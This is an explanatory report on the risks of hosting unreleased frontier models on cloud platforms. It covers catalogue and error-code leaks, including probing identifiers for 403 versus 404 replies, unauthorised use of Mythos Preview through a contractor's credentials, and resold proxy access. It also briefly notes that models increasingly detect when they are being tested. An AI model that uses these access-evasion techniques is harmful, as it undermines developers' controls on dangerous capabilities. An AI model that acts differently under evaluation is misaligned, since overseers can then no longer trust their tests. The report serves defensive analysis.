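# Security Risks of Hosting Unreleased Frontier AI Models on Third-Party Clouds

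## How an unreleased model comes to sit on another company's computers

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Few companies train such models. Two that do are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Both do much of their work on computers rented from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft. These cloud companies own data centres full of specialised chips, which customers use over a network. They also offer finished models to their own business customers. So a new model usually spends some time on another company's machines before the public can use it, and often before the public knows it exists.

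In that period, an outsider might learn of the model, use it, or copy it. The developer (the company that trained the model) cannot prevent this alone, because part of the protection depends on the host, the company whose computers store or run the model. The host has its own staff, its own software flaws, and many other customers.

### Weights, endpoints and tenants

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, the parameters that let the model process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them from theft, because a thief who copies the weights gets the product of everything expensive that went into the model. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running it cost less than half a cent per thousand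 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), by RAND's estimate. To use the model, someone who has the weights needs only chips to run it on and the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which an expert might be able to infer from the weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and may be noticed.

Ordinary users have no access to the weights. Their programs send requests to an endpoint, the network address of a running model, and get text back. Because one platform offers many models, each request also carries a model identifier, a short name such as "claude-opus-5-5". In the version of Claude that Google runs, the identifier is part of the endpoint's address, and the caller's account needs a specific permission to send requests there, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. That permission keeps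 strangers out even if they know the identifier. Anthropic's identifiers follow such a regular pattern that anyone who has seen a few could guess the next.

Permissions attach to accounts, and an account holder on a shared cloud is called a tenant. Tenant isolation refers to the barriers that keep tenants from accessing each other's data and programs. A developer that rents machines for training is a tenant alongside banks, shops and possibly its competitors.

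### From rented chips to a cloud catalogue

Developers rarely disclose where their models are held, but enough is public about Anthropic's models to trace the usual route, which begins on rented chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train and serve Claude on up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google builds. Google Cloud (2025) put the capacity at well over a gigawatt for 2026. Google Cloud (2026) expects multiple additional gigawatts from 2027, partly as cloud services and partly as chips supplied through the chipmaker Broadcom. During training, the weights are held in the memory of the rented chips and on nearby disks, where the training software periodically saves copies. The host owns this hardware, although it has no legitimate reason to read the weights. At this stage, normally only the developer's own staff can send requests to the model.

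The next step is staging, which means installing and registering the model on the platforms that will offer it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, new Claude models typically reach Anthropic's service on AWS on the same day as its own website, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* promises customers there every model at launch. Launching on several clouds on the same day requires working copies on each one beforehand, so staging adds copies of the model when the fewest people should have it.

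Who controls the new copy depends on who will run it. In a host-operated deployment the developer delivers a copy and the host runs it as a service of its own. In a developer-operated deployment the developer runs the model itself, on rented machines or behind a cloud company's login and billing. By late 2026 business customers could get Claude from the three big clouds in six ways:

| Service | Who runs the model | Whose machines |
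|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, for customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026 |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure" |

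Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS offers models from many developers, is the clearest example of a host-operated deployment. *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, describes a Model Deployment Account for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After a developer delivers its model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training the model into these accounts. The description of this copy mentions only software, but the software could not answer requests without the weights, so AWS must hold those too. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

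This is a selling point for customers, since the developer cannot see their prompts. It also means that someone who breaks into the developer's systems does not automatically gain access to Bedrock. However, the people who know most about how the model could do harm cannot directly see how it is used there, and must rely on AWS to notice problems.

An account in every region also suggests a copy of the weights in every region. Google's global endpoint for Claude similarly sends requests to any region with available capacity, and a region would need the weights to answer them. RAND warns that however thorough the security around the main copy, a thief can still take the weights if a less secure copy exists.

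Claude Platform on AWS is the developer-operated counterpart to Bedrock. Anthropic runs the model and sets usage limits, while AWS handles login, access rules and billing. When AWS opened the service to all customers, it told them that their data would go "outside the AWS security boundary" (AWS, 2026), but this phrase does not reliably indicate where the machines are. Anthropic runs the model on AWS infrastructure for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, and may also use machines elsewhere for older ones.

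Google's customers got a similar choice on 23 October 2026, when Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice president at Google Cloud, announced an Anthropic-managed option for general use alongside the existing Google-managed one (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*). Google Cloud recommends the Google-managed option to customers who want their data to stay within Google's boundary, and the Anthropic-managed option to those who want all of Anthropic's features. Under the Google-managed option, Google is the data processor, the party that handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf. It also sets the quotas and decides when to retire old models.

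Microsoft's arrangement differs in that Anthropic runs the model under both options. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that, for the version on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". Inference is the running of a trained model. Microsoft provides and manages the endpoint through which customers reach the model, according to an answer on Microsoft's documentation site.

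Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that customers can get some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models hosted on Azure, but that the Fable and Mythos models, which include Anthropic's most capable, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. The Google-managed service does include Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic has no general policy of keeping its best weights off other companies' hosts. "Anthropic infrastructure" may itself be rented, given how much computing power Anthropic gets from Google.

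OpenAI has similarly begun to offer its models on the cloud of a direct competitor, Google. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna entered private preview on Google Cloud for selected business customers in October 2026. Google processes the requests and plans to add confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory while a program works on it. The press had been writing about Astra since September, so the preview did more to limit access through Google Cloud than to keep the model secret.

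### Preview and launch

A private preview of a model that is itself unreleased carries more risk. On 7 April 2026 Google offered Claude Mythos Preview to a select group of its cloud customers (Gerstenhaber, 2026) under Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives chosen organisations the model to find security flaws. The model ran on Google's Agent Platform, and the Anthropic-managed option did not open for general use until six months later. Google therefore almost certainly had a working copy of a model that the public could not use. Requests could come from Anthropic, whichever Google staff operated the service, and employees of the chosen customers. This was a small group for a commercial service, but outsiders also managed to use Mythos Preview without permission.

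At launch the host opens the endpoint to everyone with an account. Google did so with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, stressed the safeguards meant to make it fit for general use. On Bedrock, according to AWS, an account's first request prompts an automatic attempt to enable the model, provided the caller has permission to subscribe through AWS's marketplace. Once the model is enabled, every user in the account can call it. However, Google and Microsoft still offer the Mythos models on limited terms beside the Fable models that anyone can buy, so some of a preview's conditions can remain for months after it ends.

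### What leaks, and whether anyone can stop it

If only a model's name or existence leaks, the leak can't be undone, but the damage may be modest: a spoiled announcement, a forewarned competitor, or a hint to hackers about what to look for. The techniques behind the model are worth far more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, notes that such know-how can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and treats it as a separate asset with its own security requirements.

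Unauthorised use is easier to end, because the developer or the host can revoke the intruder's credentials or shut down the endpoint. Some credentials also expire on their own. On Foundry, Anthropic tells customers to access the Mythos models with login tokens, which typically expire after an hour, instead of a standing key. Cutting off access does not undo what the intruder has already done. If the model has found a flaw in somebody's software, for example, the intruder still knows about it. A patient intruder can also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. RAND includes this method, called distillation, among 38 ways of getting at a model's weights.

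A developer has the least recourse when a model's weights are stolen. The thief can run the copy on other machines, where the developer cannot cut off access or read the logs. Bengio and colleagues explain the consequences using the example of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy, and a malicious user can retrain the model on harmful examples until its safeguards fail. Stolen weights would carry similar risks, which might well be worse because the models that companies keep closed are more capable on average.

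As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. These findings are compatible because a leak need not be a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it sounds, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The owner of a stolen model may also never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

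### Why the time before release is different

Developers use the months before release to test what a model can do and to build safeguards against its most dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anyone who obtained such a model early enough might have had it without those safeguards. The tests have also become harder to trust, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. A host may therefore be storing a model whose abilities even the developer does not fully know. RAND suggests that developers might apply strict security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

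One advantage for defenders is that hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to use the model before launch. During a preview, the developer can list every organisation that may call the model, so a request from any other account, or a sudden flood of requests from a listed one, ought to stand out. After launch, malicious requests are harder to spot because they are mixed in with millions of innocent ones.

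I would be easy to overrate this advantage, though.

It works only if somebody reads the logs, and on Bedrock AWS holds the logs. A preview is also usually open to whole organisations, whose employees and contractors the developer has never met.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a copy of a model needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should withstand. The figures come from RAND's definitions of attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

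| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
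| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The claims in the table become more tentative at higher security levels. RAND says that a system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, but only that a system at SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of the attacks that level is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

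Frontier developers do not publish their security levels, so where they stand is mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker personally estimated that most are somewhere between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of SL4.

RAND wrote its measures for developers, but when a developer rents machines, the host has to carry out many of them. At the lower security levels this helps, because a developer gets a good deal of protection just by using a modern cloud. SL3 requires data centres to be guarded or locked at all times and routinely swept for unauthorised devices. SL4 adds isolated storage for the weights, hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing where available. RAND expects that some of this may require changes to how data centres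 are set up. A developer that only rents space cannot make such changes itself, so to protect an unreleased model at SL4, it has to get every host that stores a copy to make them.

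## How cloud catalogues and error messages reveal unreleased models

A host has to list a model in its catalogue before selling it, and customers can read much of that catalogue. Google Cloud's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the model identifier, launch stage, release date, usage quotas and the regions that offer the model. AWS's *Model availability & compatibility* explains which programming interfaces and endpoints support each Bedrock model and how customers get access. Somebody has to prepare this information before launch, and any of it may become visible too early.

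CometAPI's *Claude Opus 4.7 is releasing by* reports that in April 2026, users of Google's console, the website where customers manage their cloud accounts, noticed an entry named "anthropic-claude-opus-4-7" in the settings that limit how many tokens a customer may send per minute. CometAPI sells access to AI models and profits from excitement about new ones, but the report is plausible because such a limit has to name the model it applies to.

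An outsider can also look for an unlisted model by guessing its identifier and sending a request. The request will fail and return a three-digit status code, such as 400 for a faulty request, 403 for a refusal or 404 when the service finds nothing. If a platform returns one code for registered identifiers and another for unregistered ones, anyone with an account can check whether a guessed identifier is registered.

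In early February 2026, a developer named Ben Taleb Jr. tested model names on Vertex AI, the Google service since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* reports that the made-up name "claude-sonnet-99" returned a 404 error, while "claude-sonnet-5" and "claude-opus-4.6", which Anthropic had not announced, returned a 403. DeepakNess' *Claude Opus 4.6 launching soon* quotes a Reddit user who repeated the test and got the same pattern, with a 200 for released models. This user also got a 403 when they left out the project's credentials.

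That last detail fits a rule in *Authorization checks*, part of Google's guidance for engineers. When a caller lacks permission, a service should refuse with a message that doesn't reveal whether the requested resource exists. But if the resource doesn't exist and the caller has permission to read the collection it would belong to, the service should reply "not found". Vertex AI customers can browse its model catalogue, so they may well count as such callers. If so, the service was following the rule, and the rule is too weak to protect secret models in a catalogue that also contains public ones.

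### The Fable 5.1 reply on Bedrock

On 31 August 2026, news aggregators reported a similar test on Bedrock, but this time a 404 error suggested a hidden model. A request for Claude Fable 5.1 returned a 404, while requests for invalid names returned a 400. The next day, AWS (2026) announced that Fable 5.1 was available to all customers.

AWS tells customers to expect the 400 error when a model identifier is incorrect. The accompanying message is "The provided model identifier is invalid", according to the support site AWS re:Post. The 404 is harder to interpret because AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* lists two possible causes. Either Bedrock could not find the requested resource, or the customer has not filled in a form that Anthropic requires about the intended use. AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* attributes both the "invalid"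 message and a "could not resolve the foundation model" message to configuration issues.

The 404 has at least three possible explanations. Bedrock may have registered Fable 5.1 and closed it to this account. It may have recognised the name as one of Anthropic's and found no form on file. Or it may check a name's format before looking for the model, in which case any invented name in the right format would return a 404. A tester could check the third explanation by sending an invented name in exactly Anthropic's format, such as Fable 5.7, from the same account to the same region. A 400 for that name would suggest that registration made the difference. The reported result is weaker than it looks because "invalid names" could mean anything from a near miss like this to random letters.

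A 400 error doesn't prove a model is absent, either. In *BedrockでモデルIDが合っているのに「The provided model identifier is invalid」と出てしまう* (2025), the developer amixedcolor describes getting the "invalid" message for a correct identifier because the request specified the wrong region. Account settings can matter too. AWS explained at the launch of the earlier Fable 5 that customers had to opt into data sharing with the model's provider to use it on Bedrock.

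Fable 5.1 launched a day after the test, so AWS had probably already registered the name. Given the launch date, AWS almost certainly had the weights too, though a registered name alone wouldn't show this, because a platform can register a name without loading the model. The test gave nobody access to Fable 5.1, and the reply contained no information about the model's capabilities.

### How reliable the sightings of 2026 were

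Other people found traces of unreleased Claude models throughout the year. Most of these reports come from enthusiasts, aggregators or companies that sell access to models, while the launch dates come mainly from Anthropic and the hosts.

| Date in 2026 | Platform | Signal | What later shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | Vertex AI | "claude-sonnet-5@20260203" in a screenshot of an error log, then 403 replies for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, Sonnet 5 on 30 June |
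| 16 April | Vertex AI | Opus 4.7 in quota settings | Opus 4.7, which Google announced in a post dated 15 April |
| 17 May | Google Cloud | "base-model-claude-mythos", without the usual "Preview" label | Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small group on 9 June |
| About 24 May | Vertex AI | Unconfirmed report of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 on 28 May |
| About 21 June | Unclear | The name "claude-sonnet-5" | Sonnet 5 on 30 June |
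| July | Cursor, a code editor | The code name "Honeycomb" | Opus 5 on 24 July, though the link is unconfirmed |
| 31 August | Bedrock | 404 for Fable 5.1, 400 for invalid names | Fable 5.1 on 1 September |

Every row ends in a launch, which makes the rumours look more reliable than they may have been. Anthropic released at least five models between 28 May and 1 September, never more than six weeks apart, so almost any rumour of a new Claude model that summer would soon have seemed to come true. People also forget the rumours that lead nowhere. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* notes that models have appeared in Cursor's early-access list and then vanished without shipping.

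A fairer test is whether a sighting gave the right name shortly before the launch. The sightings of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 pass, as does the June sighting of Sonnet 5, although gentic.news called the Opus 4.8 report unconfirmed at the time. The Opus 4.7 sighting hardly counts as a prediction, since the announcement *Claude Opus 4.7 on Vertex AI* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) is dated a day before the supposed leak.

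The February sighting of Sonnet 5 did not correctly predict its launch. Çıtak (2026), in *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, read the number in the identifier as a possible launch date of 3 February. Instead, Opus 4.6 launched two days after that date (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*), and the next Sonnet model was Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June, almost five months after the rumour. Anthropic may have renamed a model shortly before launch or reserved a name long before it had a model to go with it, and a 403 error looks the same in both cases.

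The original evidence was also thin. Marco's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Leak* points out that it was a screenshot on Twitter and that nobody could check the logs behind it. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet* reports that the dated name returned a 404, which seems to contradict the 403s. However, the 403s were for a name without a date, and Verdent wrote the dated name with a hyphen where the screenshot had an "@", so the strings may have been different. Verdent also warned that the date of a snapshot, a saved version of a model, is not a launch date, and cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who correctly expected Sonnet 5 later in the year. People had also added a benchmark score and a price cut to the rumour, but Intelligibberish found no support for either.

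Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos in Google Cloud* (2026) interpreted the missing "Preview" label in the May sighting as a sign of wider availability. This was half right. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for everyone, but it was named Fable, and the model called Mythos remained restricted.

If a host replies differently to a suspected model name than to a well-formed invented one, that is decent evidence that it is preparing something, but little evidence of when the model will launch or what its final name will be.

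### Anthropic's exposed drafts

Details of an unreleased Anthropic model leaked through the company's website software rather than through a model host. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The content management system (CMS) that Anthropic uses to publish parts of its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do so for some files. The company blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and secured the files after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it.

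The files included a draft announcement of a model called Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft also described Capybara, a new tier of models that were larger, more intelligent and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models. The two names seemed to refer to the same model, according to Fortune. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it a "step change". These details became public 12 days before Google and AWS began offering Mythos Preview to selected customers. The drafts revealed the model's place in Anthropic's range and the company's opinion of it, whereas an error code would have revealed at most a name.

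Anthropic said the exposure did not involve its core infrastructure, its AI systems or customer data. Better error messages on Bedrock or Vertex AI would not have prevented it. Still, the cause is similar, because a website's publishing system and a cloud catalogue both hold material prepared for later release, and a careless default setting can make it public early. Nolan adds that AI coding tools now make such mistakes easier to find, since they can write scripts that scan large collections of files and spot naming patterns.

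### What a leaked name is worth

Early news of a model can move markets. The day after the March leak, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies fell by between 5% and 9%. Investors were presumably reacting to reports of the model's hacking abilities, which a catalogue entry would not have revealed. Rivals may care more about timing. In *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest models to suit their planned stock market listings. A company that learns of a rival's launch a week early can bring its own forward. But a new Claude model comes out every few weeks, so a competitor would have to assume that one was coming anyway.

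Because access depends on permissions, an intruder gains very little from a model's name alone. AWS publishes the name and launch date of a restricted model in *Claude Mythos Preview*. The name is more useful to an intruder who already has a way past the permissions, and outsiders did guess the location of Mythos Preview. But if knowing the name is enough to get in, the permissions have failed, and hiding the name would only have delayed the discovery.

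### Hiding the names, and the cost to customers

The obvious remedy is to give the same reply for a hidden model as for one that does not exist. Under web standards, a server may send a 404 instead of a 403 if its owner does not want to acknowledge that something exists, as MDN's *403 Forbidden* explains. Amazon's storage service instead returns a 403 for a missing file if the caller has no permission to list the files, according to AWS re:Post. Either code works if the platform uses it in both cases, with the same wording.

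Vague error messages make honest mistakes harder to fix. In *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)*, a customer, Carlos_Rossi_Souto, asked Google for help after getting a 404 and could not tell whether the model was missing or just not enabled for that project. Amixedcolor, the developer with the wrong region, searched the web for the cause and found no answer. Google prefers the 403 partly because, its engineers argue, customers find it confusing to get "not found" until they have just enough permission to see "permission denied". To help customers, Google Cloud names the missing permission in the error message and links to a troubleshooting tool, though the message still says the resource "may not exist".

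Hosts could avoid most of this drawback by limiting the uniform, vague reply to model names they have not announced, whether or not those names are registered. Once a model is public, they can safely tell customers that they need to fill in a form, change region or ask for access. The vague reply would still hinder testers in a private preview whose permissions are set up wrongly, but they usually have someone to ask. Hosts must also keep unannounced names out of quota pages, model lists and documentation, where people could find them without guessing.

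Another option is to register the model under a random code name. OpenAI reportedly called one of its models "Spud" before release, a name that reveals neither a version number nor a size. Nobody can guess such a name by extending a pattern, but it offers no protection once it appears on a visible list, as the speculation about "Honeycomb" showed. The developer also has to switch to the public name at launch, and testers must then update their programs and permission rules, which can introduce new mistakes.

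Registering a model's name as late as possible leaves less time for anyone to find it, but also less time to test permissions, quotas and billing in every region, so customers may run into faults on launch day. Late registration also doesn't help with a private preview, because testers need a working name from the first day, possibly months before the public launch.

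## How outsiders have gained use of restricted models

In April 2026, a group of enthusiasts ran Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. They combined a good guess at the model's location with a login that already worked. Knowing the location would not have helped if the platform had refused their requests.

### The Mythos Preview case

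Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names 11 outside partners that could use it, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 further organisations. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and written working attacks. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had such a tool, so the plan depended on preventing anyone else from using the model.

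Anthropic's plan to restrict access to its Mythos model failed on the first day, when unauthorized users gained access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. The users also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints long passages of Bloomberg's report, explains how the users gained access. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord that hunts for information about unreleased models. Its members used bots to search GitHub, where programmers publish code, and other unsecured websites for details that AI developers had left there. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and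 had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software for that job.

The group had to guess where Mythos Preview was, so the contractor's worker presumably didn't know. They knew the format Anthropic had used for other models' locations, and Bloomberg's source said a recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps leading developers train AI, had revealed such details. According to VKTR, the group tried several strategies before one worked.

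Once they had access, they asked for harmless things such as simple websites and avoided anything to do with hacking, hoping Anthropic would not notice. They had been using the model regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report. The source said they could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told AFP that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). It also said it had no evidence of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

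| Claim | Basis | Anthropic's statement to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview from 7 April | Unnamed source, documents, screenshots, live demonstration | It was investigating a report of this |
| They got in through a contractor's permissions | Unnamed source | It mentioned a vendor's environment but gave no method |
| They guessed the location from Anthropic's naming format | Unnamed source | It did not address this |
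| They could use other unreleased models | Unnamed source | It did not address this |
| The access went no further than the vendor | Anthropic | It had no evidence that the access went further |

The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model. The account of how they got in depends on one person, though Anthropic's mention of a vendor is consistent with it. The claim about other unreleased models has the least support.

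Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation or said when it shut the group out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but was repeating Bloomberg's report from two days earlier. Anthropic's assurance about its own systems still dates from the first days of the investigation, and "no evidence" means little unless readers know what the logs recorded. The company may have learned of the intrusion from journalists, since it said it was investigating "a report". If so, its own monitoring had missed two weeks of use.

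### Could the same thing happen on a large cloud?

AFP describes the group's way in as a computer system that Anthropic keeps for outside vendors, and Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* adds that it is separate from the systems that serve paying customers. The group did not break into Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The vendor system may well have run on rented cloud machines, but nothing in the reports suggests that a cloud company's own security failed.

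The blogger Kyars (2026) argues that the real fault was the scope of the contractor's permission rather than the guessable address, since plenty of internal names are guessable. The argument is that the permission covered the whole vendor environment, so anyone with it and the right address could use the model. This is an inference, and Kyars notes that no credible public source gives the actual address. It is a good inference, though, because a broad permission would also explain how the group could have reached other unreleased models.

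A cloud host can avoid this mistake by granting access to each restricted model separately. On Bedrock, the name of Mythos Preview is public, so the access permission alone must keep outsiders out.

However, separate permissions would not stop an approved user from lending out a login. The host can check that a request carries valid credentials from an approved account, but it usually can't tell who is typing. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". That slightly overstates the problem, since software does enforce access controls, but it enforces whatever list of users it is given, and the contractor's worker was already on a list.

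The case also suggests that intruders may not stand out during a preview, even though few people have a reason to call the model. The group sent mundane requests from an environment meant for testing models, so a filter looking for hacking prompts would have missed them. At a Project Glasswing partner, such a filter would flag legitimate work, because the partners were given the model to look for security flaws.

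Restricting a model also gives some people a reason to try to gain access to it. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's publicity for Mythos to a "capture the flag exercise", a contest in which hackers win by breaking in. The Discord group seems to have had roughly this attitude. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to cause damage.

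### The alleged resale of "claude-oceanus-v1-p"

A second report of leaked access, with much weaker evidence, appeared in June 2026. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that tracks unreleased AI products, reported that the identifier "claude-oceanus-v1-p" appeared on 3 June in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses before release, reportedly got access at around the same time. By 5 June, people were posting on X what they said were Oceanus's outputs.

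Cyber Security News reported in *Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026) that somebody had resold access within hours through a proxy service based in China. Such a service passes customers' requests to the model under someone else's account. The reported price was $16 per million input tokens (those a customer sends to the model). Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the wider group of red teamers while it investigated.

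Anthropic had not confirmed any of these claims when VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* reviewed them in early June. It had not announced the model or commented on the record about a resale or a pause. Cyber Security News does not identify the seller or say who first reported the sale. Its account of the timing is also inconsistent. The opening says the compromise happened before the evaluation formally began, but a later passage says the resale happened after the red teamers had received the model.

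The posted outputs are not conclusive, because an approved tester could have shared them without selling anything, and the posters could have been wrong about which model they were using. TestingCatalog wrote that nobody had independently confirmed the quality of the outputs. Its broader claim that a successor to Mythos Preview was in testing has stronger support, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Oceanus may have been a working name for one of them, but this is a guess.

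The model may have been Fable 5, which buyers would have got about six days before everyone else, or Mythos 5, which the public could not buy even after launch.

### The trade in pooled and stolen accounts

Oceanus would have been an unusual product in the large existing market for resold access to AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab into proxies known in China as "transfer stations". These proxies advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, and charge as little as a tenth of the official price for Claude. They keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and by selling customers' prompts and answers as training data. Some also substitute a different model without telling the customer, so someone who had paid for Oceanus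 could not be sure of having used it.

Researchers at the login company Okta described one such service, Poison Claude, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. It pools many Bedrock accounts to take advantage of the $100 in free credit that AWS offers on them. A customer pays in cryptocurrency, receives a key, and changes a few settings so that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends its requests to Poison Claude. The service forwards each request through one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer.

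Poison Claude charges between 5% and 15% of the official price, so each $100 of free credit brings in only $5 to $15. The business therefore needs a steady supply of new accounts, which other businesses provide. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists account farms, sellers of phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers of fake identities and dealers in unused quotas. Lawfare reports that when fake papers are not enough, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie, but a recruited person can supply both.

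The customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, where Anthropic prohibits the use of its products. Companies that want to copy the model also use proxies. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax earlier in 2026 of running more than 16 million interactions through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages fewer than 700 interactions per account, which one busy programmer could produce, so an investigator looking at one account at a time might see nothing wrong.

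The models that Okta found on sale at Poison Claude, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, were all ones that anybody could buy. New accounts can't call restricted models such as Mythos, no matter how many a reseller creates. To sell access to Mythos, a reseller would have to steal credentials from an approved organisation or pay someone there to help.

One such account would be enough, because the proxy works the same way with any account. An approved account has a known owner and normally a usage limit, so sharing it among thousands of customers would quickly attract attention. It would make more sense for the reseller to charge a few customers a high price. Cyber Security News described the Oceanus price as well above Anthropic's standard rates, which fits this reasoning but does not show that the sale took place.

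Short-lived login tokens, such as those for Mythos on Microsoft's cloud, would help against a thief who copies a credential, but much less against a dishonest employee, who can log in again.

### An approved partner under suspicion

Another dispute that June concerned an organisation to which Anthropic had given access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news outlet Semafor that one reason was a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions.

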